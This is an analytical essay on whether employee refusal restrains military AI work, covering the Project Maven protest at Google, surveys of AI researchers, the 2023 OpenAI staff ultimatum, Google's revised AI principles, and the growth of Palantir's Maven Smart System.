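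Zhang and colleagues then asked those who opposed each kind of work what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Of everyone surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

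Industry workers expressed milder views in a spring 2020 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that, of 160 AI professionals at American companies, about 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter felt negative.

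The researchers also ran a small experiment in which each person read about one hypothetical contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers. Across the experiment, public protest and resigning or threatening to resign were among the least popular responses. People who disliked a contract mostly said they would avoid the work or tell a superior about their concerns.

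The exact percentages are not reliable. Only 4% of the people CSET contacted replied, and the 42% is eight willing people out of 19. The two surveys also covered different technologies, one a headset and the other systems that choose whom to kill. Respondents to the 2019 survey were more likely to work at universities than the people who ignored it, so the question about their own organisation was remote for many of them. But both surveys suggest that opposition depends heavily on how the military wants to use the technology. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the think tank's results with another survey, which also found most tech professionals comfortable working on Defense Department projects.

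Only 17% of the CSET survey respondents who answered the question said they always knew who was funding the projects they worked on. Employees can't refuse military work they don't know about, as Google's early secrecy over Maven showed.

There is little newer evidence. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers the question about resigning since 2019, and *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports little research beyond anecdotal case studies on whether ethical worries keep AI companies away from defence work. The closest recent survey is of people about to enter the industry. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Overall, respondents ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations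 in choosing a job. Among the 90 who were in their fourth year or had just graduated, 48% had no concern about the military using their labour and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned.

Many gave practical reasons for applying to companies whose conduct troubled them. They needed a job, or they thought someone else would do the work if they didn't. Several would have refused to build weapons. One said that a company's sale of cloud services to the military would not stop them from applying, though it might affect whether they accepted an offer.

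The respondents also underestimated how many others shared their concerns. Although 30% were concerned about military use of their work, they guessed that only 17% of people in their field were. This matters for collective action because people who expect to be alone have good reason to keep quiet. A petition with a visible, growing list of names corrects the mistake, which may partly explain why the Maven letter grew so fast. The sample is too small and student-heavy to support many conclusions about frontier labs. But all of these students' universities taught AI ethics in some form, so the results give little support to Belfield's hope that ethics courses might make the next generation more engaged.

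### Why 31% became 0.3%

About a dozen of the roughly 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter resigned over the project, or 0.3%. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to, a share about a hundred times larger. The two figures measure different things, and most of the differences would produce a gap even if everyone had answered honestly. Some researchers surely do say they would leave and then stay, since a survey answer doesn't commit anyone to act.

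The 31% includes people who would only threaten to leave, while the 0.3% leaves out Google employees who privately told a manager they were thinking of quitting, because nobody counted them. The survey question was also about lethal autonomous weapons, which researchers disliked far more than surveillance. Its respondents were published machine-learning researchers, many of them at universities, whereas anyone at Google could sign the letter, including people much less likely to find an equally good job.

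The number of resignations also depends on timing. About two weeks after news of the resignations broke, Google announced that it would drop the contract. Anyone who had planned to leave in the autumn if nothing changed no longer had a reason to, so a successful threat to resign results in few resignations.

The 31% is also a share of everyone surveyed, whether or not they objected to autonomous weapons, while the 0.3% is a share of signers, who had all objected to Maven. The 42% figure for opponents of autonomous weapons is a closer comparison, and it makes the gap wider. Neither the 0.3% nor the 31% can predict how many people would quit a frontier lab today. The 0.3% probably underestimates how many Google employees were prepared to leave over Maven, and the 31% is almost certainly far too high.

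### When does refusal cost more than the contract earns?

An employer facing a protest has to compare what the work will earn with what the departures will cost. A simple version of the sum is:

*departures needed = (contract revenue × profit margin) ÷ cost of losing one person*

The revenue figures below come from the reporting on Maven and JEDI. The other two inputs are assumptions, chosen for illustration:

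- **Profit margin: 30%.** Google has not published its margin on this work.
- **Cost of each departure: $400,000.** Belfield cites a 2018 report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The assumption is that losing one costs the company a year's pay in recruitment and delayed work.

| Contract | Revenue | Assumed profit | Departures needed to wipe it out |
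|---|---|---|---|
| Google's share of Maven | $15 million | $4.5 million | 12 |
| One year of Maven at the highest figure in Google's emails | $250 million | $75 million | 188 |
| JEDI, over ten years | $10 billion | $3 billion | 7,500 |

The dozen in the top row matches the number of people who actually resigned only by coincidence. The figure for Maven would fall to 4 if each departure cost three times as much, and rise to 34 if it cost a third as much. The differences between the rows are more reliable. A few dozen determined specialists could make a contract like Maven unprofitable, whereas a contract like JEDI would stay profitable even if several thousand left.

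Google's executives also had to guess how many more employees might leave. If 0.3% of the 4,000 signers left, the cost would be about $4.8 million, slightly more than the assumed profit on Maven. If 31% left, it would be nearly $500 million. An executive who thought even 1% would leave had a financial reason to give way, and could not find out the real figure without risking the loss of those employees. This uncertainty favoured the protesters as long as the contract was small.

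The same calculation does less to explain why Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018. Even if all 4,000 signers had quit, the cost would have been $1.6 billion, about half of the assumed profit. Google's poor chance of winning partly explains the decision. If that chance was one in ten, the expected profit falls to $300 million, and 750 departures would have been enough to cancel it out. That is still far more departures than anyone had seen, so either executives feared much larger losses than these assumptions allow or staff pressure was only a small part of the decision.

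The weakest assumption is that every departure harms the employer equally. A large company can easily replace one engineer, but losing the only five people who understand a system may stop the project. If nearly everyone threatens to leave at once, the employer has to consider the survival of the whole company rather than the value of a contract. OpenAI's directors faced this situation in November 2023.

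### The OpenAI staff ultimatum

On Friday 17 November, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. By Monday employees were circulating a letter demanding that the directors resign and Altman return. About 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day 747 of the 770 staff (97%) had signed, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

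The signers threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and they had little to lose because Microsoft, they wrote, had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*). The people who resigned over Maven had no such guarantee. OpenAI's staff had scarce skills, near-unanimity and an employer ready to take them all, so they were about as strong as employees can be on most of Belfield's factors. They also had support from senior figures. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, was the first to sign, according to The Verge Today (2026), and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed.

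The directors had been trying to control the company's leadership. Tasha McCauley, one of them, testified in 2026 that they had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them. She also described growing doubts about whether the board had meaningful oversight of OpenAI's commercial arm when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts similar evidence from Murati, who swore that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

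When the directors tried to dismiss a chief executive they distrusted, the employees' revolt removed their power to do so. A board without that power will struggle to impose any later restraint that its chief executive opposes. This does not show that the staff defeated a plan to slow AI down, because the board's public complaint was about candour and it had not announced that it would stop or delay any system.

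The signatures don't show that 97% of the staff opposed stronger oversight. McCauley said the directors had heard reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Others signed out of concern for safety. Campbell, a former employee whose safety team OpenAI later closed, told the court she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a press report republished by SarkariForms.

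Her fear was reasonable, and the directors had few options. If they had refused to give in and the staff had carried out the threat, most of OpenAI's researchers could have resumed their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority over them.

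## Google's AI principles and the removal of the weapons pledge

The Maven protesters had good reason to ask for a lasting policy as well as the end of one project, because they could not expect to keep the bargaining power they had in the spring of 2018. Signers change jobs, reporters lose interest, and the next contract may be valuable enough for a company to wait out a protest. Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Diane Greene told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract. The principles included the weapons pledge, which Google removed less than seven years later.

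### What Google promised

CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that Google had been working on a patchwork of policies on the questions the principles cover for years before the protest. But executives had promised the principles to staff who were complaining about Maven, so the protest probably explains why Google released them when it did and why they give weapons such prominence.

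Google first set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and protecting privacy, and then four kinds of AI application it would not pursue:

- Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury.
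- Tools that collect or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Anything whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google left itself room to weigh benefits against risks only in the entry on overall harm. It refused weapons whatever their benefits.

Just below the list, Sundar Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He said the company would actively look for more such work. The Maven signers had asked Google never to build "warfare technology", a term that could easily cover software for training soldiers.

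Reactions to Google's principles were mixed. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the headline of his article, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the pledge. Castelino thought it unclear whether the principles could hold Google to account or keep it out of another project like Maven.

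### Would the rule have stopped Maven?

Castelino's doubt was justified, because it isn't clear that the weapons clause would have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued, much as Greene had in the spring, that drawing labelled boxes on video did not "directly" facilitate injury. An employee could have answered that "implementation" covers how the customer uses a product, and that the Pentagon was already using Maven for strikes. Both readings are reasonable, so a review under the new rule could have led to the same dispute.

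The surveillance clause had a similar weakness. Google did not say which international norms it meant, and governments have never agreed on a list of norms for spying.

General-purpose products were harder still to judge, because nobody designs a cloud server mainly to hurt people. For these, Google said it would consider how close a product was to a harmful use, whether it was unique or widely available, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was supplying general tools or building something custom. Under these tests, the same object detector might be acceptable as a free download but unacceptable as a custom system for an air force. The distinction is sensible, but it gives a seller a reason to describe custom work as generic, which is how Google had described its Maven work when the story broke.

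### Who decided

Google interpreted its AI principles itself, and the published text gave neither employees nor outsiders a way to appeal. In December 2018 the company said it had set up three levels of review: a team for everyday cases, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. The contracts where following the principles was most likely to cost Google revenue would therefore go to the people responsible for that revenue. The process did stop some things, including a general-purpose facial recognition service that Google said at the time it was holding back.

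Employees could read about the system in general terms in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), which has a ten-page chapter on internal governance and risk management. Information about a particular military customer was harder to find. When DeepMind employees protested against military contracts in May 2024, they relied on press reports in their letter for what Google was selling to the Israeli military, according to TIME.

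The reviewers may not have known much more. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company had limited insight into how governments used its cloud. Reviewers can check a product's intended use before the sale, but not its "implementation" if nobody at the company can see it.

### Leaving JEDI and coming back

The principles had their first big test in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked the security certifications required for parts of the contract. It added that it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had divided it among several suppliers. Such a division would have let Google leave jobs that conflicted with its principles to other suppliers, instead of having to run whatever the Pentagon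 put on its servers.

The rule probably had some influence on Google's decision, though the company had other good reasons to make it. The missing certifications alone might have kept Google out, and citing ethics as well was an easy way to please the staff. But Google didn't have to mention its principles, and doing so risked irritating a customer it still wanted.

The Pentagon abandoned JEDI in 2021. In December 2022 it divided the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google still had its weapons and surveillance exclusions, so it evidently thought they allowed it to run cloud services for the Pentagon. By December 2025 the Pentagon was offering all its personnel a platform powered by Google's Gemini chatbot, and in March 2026 Google supplied them with Gemini agents for unclassified work, as International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly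 Ashamed'* reported.

### DeepMind's stricter promises

The 2018 principles were arguably weaker than the terms under which Google bought DeepMind, the London AI lab, in 2014. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, resigned from the lab in June 2026 over Google's new contract for classified Pentagon work. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he quotes Demis Hassabis describing a condition of the sale, that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve "military or intelligence purposes". TIME's version is "military or surveillance purposes". The sale agreement isn't public, so its scope is uncertain, but a ban on military use would have excluded Maven and much of the work that Pichai's list allowed.

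DeepMind's founders had also tried to make their terms enforceable. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It gave an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence (a system that could do any intellectual task a human can) the lab might create. One of Hodson's sources said the board gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". But according to TIME, an ethics board, apparently the same one, met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the company-wide AI principles.

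After that, the promise lost its force as Google reorganised. DeepMind's leaders unsuccessfully sought more autonomy in 2021. Google merged the lab with Google Brain in 2023 and included DeepMind's models in the cloud software it sold to governments and armed forces. One DeepMind employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

Nearly 200 people, about 5% of the lab, signed the May 2024 letter. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to the lab's technology, and set up a new body to prevent them from regaining it. Three months later, the company had done none of this, according to TIME's sources. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had replied that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and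 that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Her answer was based on the 2018 principles, while the signers wanted something closer to the 2014 condition.

Also in 2018, DeepMind and many individuals, including Hassabis and Jeff Dean, signed a public pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. They promised not to take part in or support the "development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge did not cover Maven, because humans still chose the targets, but "support" is a broad word. Google could not revise the promises that individuals had made in their own names.

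Turner argues that signers who stayed at Google after the 2026 contract should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer hold it, or quit. Whether they broke the pledge depends on what counts as support. If support includes selling a general-purpose model to an armed force that might build it into a weapon, staying seems inconsistent with the pledge. A narrower reading would clear them, but Turner complains that they have not publicly defended one. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Dean left Google in August 2026, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the pledge.

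### What Google deleted in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced new principles in Google's post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that the company was "updating" the old ones to focus on bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. They did not mention that Google had removed its list of applications it would not pursue. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post.

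Google's *AI Principles* contains the full revised text, which differs from the 2018 version as follows:

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Likely benefits must "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Likely benefits must "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No clause |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No clause, though a general commitment to privacy remains |
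| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |
| Human control | AI under "appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Military work | Named examples of permitted work | No examples |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One of four factors in judging a use | Not in the principles, but Google said in the announcement that it would consider this |

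In 2025 Google made a subtle change to its clause on international law. It replaced its 2018 promise not to build a certain kind of product with a promise to follow procedures such as due diligence. A company can follow those procedures carefully and still approve the sale of such a product.

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks for developing it safely. They also thought that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies sharing democratic values should help build AI that "supports national security". In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis added that capable models were now available from many sources. He said that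 he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but that some countries were building them.

The argument from competition is the strongest of these. If authoritarian governments are arming themselves with AI, a leading lab's refusal to help democracies has a drawback that Google's 2018 list did not address. But that is an argument for working on some weapons, and Hassabis didn't make it openly. His examples of useful work were defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. Google could have worked on both without changing its 2018 principles, which named cybersecurity as permitted work and did not rule out defence against biological attack.

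The argument that models are widely available has some force, since a company achieves little by refusing to sell what others give away. It is less convincing for custom military systems, where the customer wants a particular company's engineers. The public framework Google cited as the basis of its latest progress report, from the American standards agency NIST, helps organisations manage risks but does not specify which weapons to refuse.

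Google may also have had political reasons. AFP noted that the revision came a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, though the timing alone doesn't establish why the company acted. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. It also angered many engineers at DeepMind, and Nolan traces the lab's 2026 union drive to the change.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

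Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition to pursue his life's goal of building artificial general intelligence. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied, saying that the world had become much more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He said respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

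Turner's reply is that Hassabis had himself announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance, so both statements can't be true.

Hassabis has a point about the weighing of benefits and risks, which appears in both versions in almost the same words. But in 2018 Google applied that weighing to overall harm and listed weapons separately, with no exception for useful ones. Turner is therefore right about the documents, although someone who considered the weighing central might read the exclusions as examples of work that would fail it. Hassabis may still be describing how executives had always made these decisions. If so, the weapons clause meant less to them in 2018 than employees believed.

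Before February 2025, an employee who opposed a weapons contract could point to the weapons pledge and ask whether the work fell under it. Now they have to argue that the contract's harms outweigh its benefits, often without knowing what the customer plans to do. Hassabis told Axios that he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to make these judgements. Google's public page, *Our AI Principles*, describes a governance process that runs from model development to monitoring after launch, but does not identify who makes the decisions.

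### The drone contest

The best evidence for trusting the committees comes from a year after the deletion. In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, turning spoken words such as "left" into digital instructions. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February the company told the government it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, from records its journalists had seen, that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

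Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of resources, according to The Next Web. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reported that a spokesperson also said the company wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective". The ethics review is the more plausible reason, because it would be odd for Google to discover a shortage of resources within weeks of entering the contest. However, the records show only that the review came before the withdrawal.

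If so, Google turned down work close to weapons when it no longor had a written rule against them. This suggests that the 2025 deletion did not remove all restraint. But it also means the restraint depended on the reviewers, whose successors may judge differently. Google had still entered the contest, and the public learned of the review only because someone showed the records to Bloomberg.

The withdrawal probably did little to slow the technology. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir also advanced past the first round, according to BGR. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that even Anthropic submitted a proposal, while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models.

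A review like this also needs a specific use to examine, which the drone contest provided. The classified contract Google signed that April allows any lawful use, so reviewers would have to weigh benefits and harms without knowing what most of the uses will be.

### Were the principles ever more than words?

Critics who think such principles are empty have much evidence from 2018 to 2025. Google sold cloud services to the Pentagon and the Israeli military while the weapons clause was in force, and JEDI is the only large military contract it is publicly known to have given up partly because of its principles. When the exclusions became inconvenient, executives removed them without asking for anyone else's consent. They had prepared for this in 2018, when Google promised a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

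Google's decision to delete the clause and accept the criticism that followed suggests that the clause had some effect. Google may have wanted to end the embarrassment of employees repeatedly quoting it, as they did in the 2024 DeepMind letter, which Ibrahim had to answer in front of the staff. If so, the clause was at least useful to protesters, who could accuse executives of breaking the company's own rules without first having to persuade them that military work was wrong.

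Google may also have wanted the freedom to take on work that the clause forbade. Its entry into the drone contest a year later fits this explanation, since software for commanding a drone swarm comes much closer to directly facilitating injury than software for labelling video. Google's internal discussions of the change aren't public, and it may have had both motives. The clause had some effect while it lasted, though far less than the Maven signers had asked for.

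## What happened to Maven after Google left

Google's engineers worked on Maven until March 2019, and the Pentagon continued the project without them. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using software that had grown out of Maven, and the software had helped American forces strike thousands of targets in Iran. This history is a good test of the most common objection to employee refusal, that somebody else will do the work anyway.

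### Palantir takes over

The data-analysis company Palantir stepped in shortly after Google withdrew and has been Maven's main commercial partner ever since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Palantir may not have taken over Google's part of the work, because the internal email about that handover didn't name the new company. ECS Federal, through which Google had held its contract, kept working on Maven. Amazon supplied cloud computing, and Anduril, a young weapons company, had joined in 2018.

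Palantir's main product for the project is the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on one map. Software still draws boxes around objects in drone and satellite footage, but the boxes now appear alongside radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. A user can select a detected target, see which aircraft or other weapons could reach it, compare them by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. The system is close to the "Google Earth for war" that Drew Cukor had wanted from Google.

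People still choose the targets, so the system isn't a lethal autonomous weapon. But in 2018 Google's managers and staff argued about how far labeling images was from using a weapon, and a user can now go from one to the other in a few clicks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the steps publicly in March 2026 and said that users could go from identifying a target to "actioning" it "all from one system".

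In 2022 the Biden administration split Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The NGA took over the computer vision, the part closest to Google's old work, while the Pentagon office paid for the Smart System's licences. That October, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that lawmakers were holding up the transfer. It went through in 2023, when Maven became a "program of record" at the NGA, according to a Palantir press release that DefenseScoop (2026) quoted. A program of record is an approved programme with its own place in the defence budget.

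On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, told officials to make the Smart System a program of record too, by the end of September. He also moved its administration from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) notes that the change would bring steadier funding, which also makes the system harder for a later government to drop.

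### Budget, users and use in war

Palantir's software moved from prototype to production in May 2024 with a first order of $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations in a region or a field such as transport. The later figures in this table come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), which draws on the Pentagon's budget documents.

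| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | $15 million over 18 months | Google's share of the original deal |
| May 2024 | Up to $480 million over five years | Palantir's Smart System contract |
| May 2025 | Up to nearly $1.3 billion, through 2029 | The same contract, with a higher ceiling |
| Fiscal year 2027 | More than $1.5 billion (requested) | Wider access to the Smart System |

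Palantir's contract figures are ceilings, and the Pentagon may spend less. The wider budget line that pays for the system's licences, engineering and computing rose from about $103 million in fiscal 2025 to $240 million in 2026. The Pentagon wants more than $2 billion for it in 2027, though Congress can cut that request, and over $1.9 billion in each of the following four years.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That total may include many people who rarely log in. Stanley's office said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available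 service-wide*).

Allies are buying Maven too. Poland signed a contract in November, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*, put the price at about $300 million for five years.

The heaviest known use of Maven was in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS wrote that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials who want money for a system have an incentive to overstate what it did. One former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's March demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial", and denied that AI was running the war. But even if Maven contributed much less than its supporters claim, it has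 become central to how the United States fights.

### "Someone else will do it"

The replaceability objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If one company's employees refuse the work, another company will do it.
2. The other company will do it just as quickly, just as well and at no greater cost.
3. So the refusal changes only who gets paid.

A manager who is about to reassign a task can say this to an engineer, and a customer with other bidders can say it to a company.

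**Another company did the work.** The Pentagon got its detection software, its map and much that Google had never contracted to build. But whether another company will do the work depends on what its workers choose. If engineers at Palantir and Amazon had refused too, the Pentagon would have had real trouble, and anyone who takes a job because "someone else will" helps to make that prediction true. A general refusal was unlikely in 2018, since Microsoft and Amazon were already working with the military.

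Google's departure may have delayed Maven, but there is no public evidence that it did. Google finished its contract, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find a replacement. Maven also kept its funding. House and Senate negotiators on the defence bill for fiscal 2021 agreed to the Pentagon's full $250 million request for Maven, the annual figure Aileen Black had told her Google colleagues to expect.

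During the five years between Google's exit and the production contract of May 2024, the product became much broader and Congress caused at least one delay. Blaming the protest for the rest of the apparent slowness would require knowing how fast Google would have worked. With thousands of its employees objecting, Google might well have been slower than a company that wanted the job.

Public evidence doesn't show whether Maven's software was worse without Google. The best public measure of the Smart System's performance comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using the system matched the output of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This compares the system with the methods of 2003 rather than with what Google would have built. Google had some of the world's best computer-vision researchers,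 though Cukor had failed to get its two leading AI groups for Maven even before the protest. Counts of targets processed or struck also don't measure how often the software was wrong.

The 2027 request is about 150 times Google's annual share of the first deal, but it would buy a far larger product for far more people, so the ratio doesn't show whether the price rose. *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) reports that much of the information about Palantir's pricing is classified.

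Google's departure could have either lowered or raised what the government pays for Maven. Feinberg moved the Maven contracts to an Army agreement with Palantir that includes volume discounts. The U.S. Army says the government can spend up to $10 billion under the agreement over as long as ten years. But a customer that depends on one supplier has little bargaining power, and a competitor of Google's size might have helped. In August 2026, Feinberg told officials to find up to $243.9 million for Palantir services in a one-page memo that didn't identify the products.

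There is strong evidence for the objection's claim that the work would continue, but little for its other claims. Its conclusion also depends on the assumption that a refusal has no effects outside the project, and Google's withdrawal did have some, including the weapons pledge.

The work went to Palantir and Anduril, which, as Fortune (2024) reported, have for years built their whole business on defence. People who join them know what they will be working on, so the protest moved Maven from a workforce that objected to it to one that probably objects much less. If the Pentagon later wants something more troubling from Maven, fewer of the people building it are likely to complain. Supporters of refusal should count this as a drawback, but they seldom do.

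### What refusal can still achieve

Defenders of refusal can reply that it delays the work, makes it more expensive, sets a norm for other companies, or at least spares the person refusing from complicity. Maven gives substantial support only to the claim about norms, and only for a few years. There is no evidence on whether refusal made the work more expensive.

Another company's refusal eight years later is better evidence for delay. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had powered the Smart System's language features, because Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove the model from their military work. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to replace it. Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research, described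 the difficulty in remarks that CSIS quotes: "It wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily." Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has since said that Maven uses models from xAI and OpenAI, among others.

Executives made that decision, but a refusal by employees would cause delay too. The length of the delay depends on how much the customer has built around one supplier and how many others it has already cleared to do the job. In 2018 the Pentagon had built very little around Google. The customer also learns from the experience. Michael promised that the department would never again depend on a single model, so the next lab to refuse will cause less trouble.

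There is a better case that the protest strengthened a norm against military work, although the norm was older than the protest. Fortune reported that established internet companies had avoided military work while they tried to recruit and keep left-leaning engineers, and DeepMind had set its condition against military use in 2014. The protest made that reluctance more public and led Google to write some of it into the principles it cited when it withdrew from JEDI. The norm never constrained Amazon or Microsoft, and money and political pressure ended it in the 2020s. By mid-2026, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX had all agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

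The argument about clean hands doesn't depend on results. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who badly needs work and hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, someone keener will take it and push the research further. Williams argued that this doesn't settle what George should do, because people are responsible for their own actions in a way they aren't for what others do in their place.

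An engineer who resigned from Google in May 2018 can truthfully say that they did not go on to build the system used in Iran. The claim is weaker for someone who signed the letter and stayed, since Google kept working on Maven for months and later returned to military AI. Whether it is worth refusing to take part in work that will go ahead anyway is a moral question that can't be answered from Maven's later history. Avoiding personal involvement is a reason to refuse, but it isn't evidence that refusal restrains anyone else.

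### A supplier that might leave again

The clearest lasting effect of the protest was on Google's reputation at the Pentagon. On 18 March 2026 the New York Times, citing two people familiar with discussions between Google and the Pentagon, reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven. A former official added that a recent court brief supporting Anthropic, signed by several Google researchers, had reminded officials of the old protests. Some in the administration worried that Google might agree to broad military use of its AI and then back out again. The sources were anonymous, but it is striking that some Pentagon officials still distrusted Google over a $15 million contract after nearly eight years.

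Despite this distrust, the Pentagon was already offering Google's Gemini to all its staff. A week before the Times article, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) described the company as quietly expanding its Pentagon work while its rivals argued in public. About six weeks after the Times article, Google had a classified contract as well. Officials who doubted Google evidently either thought it useful enough to take the risk or lost the argument to colleagues who did.

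This kind of doubt can help restrain military AI, because a customer who fears that a supplier will withdraw has good reason not to build anything vital on its products. Google's employees therefore had some influence over the Pentagon's choices in 2026 because their predecessors had won in 2018, and the signatures on the court brief mattered more to officials who remembered that. But the Pentagon can buy from other companies, so distrust of Google restrains a military system only if Google has something that other suppliers lack.

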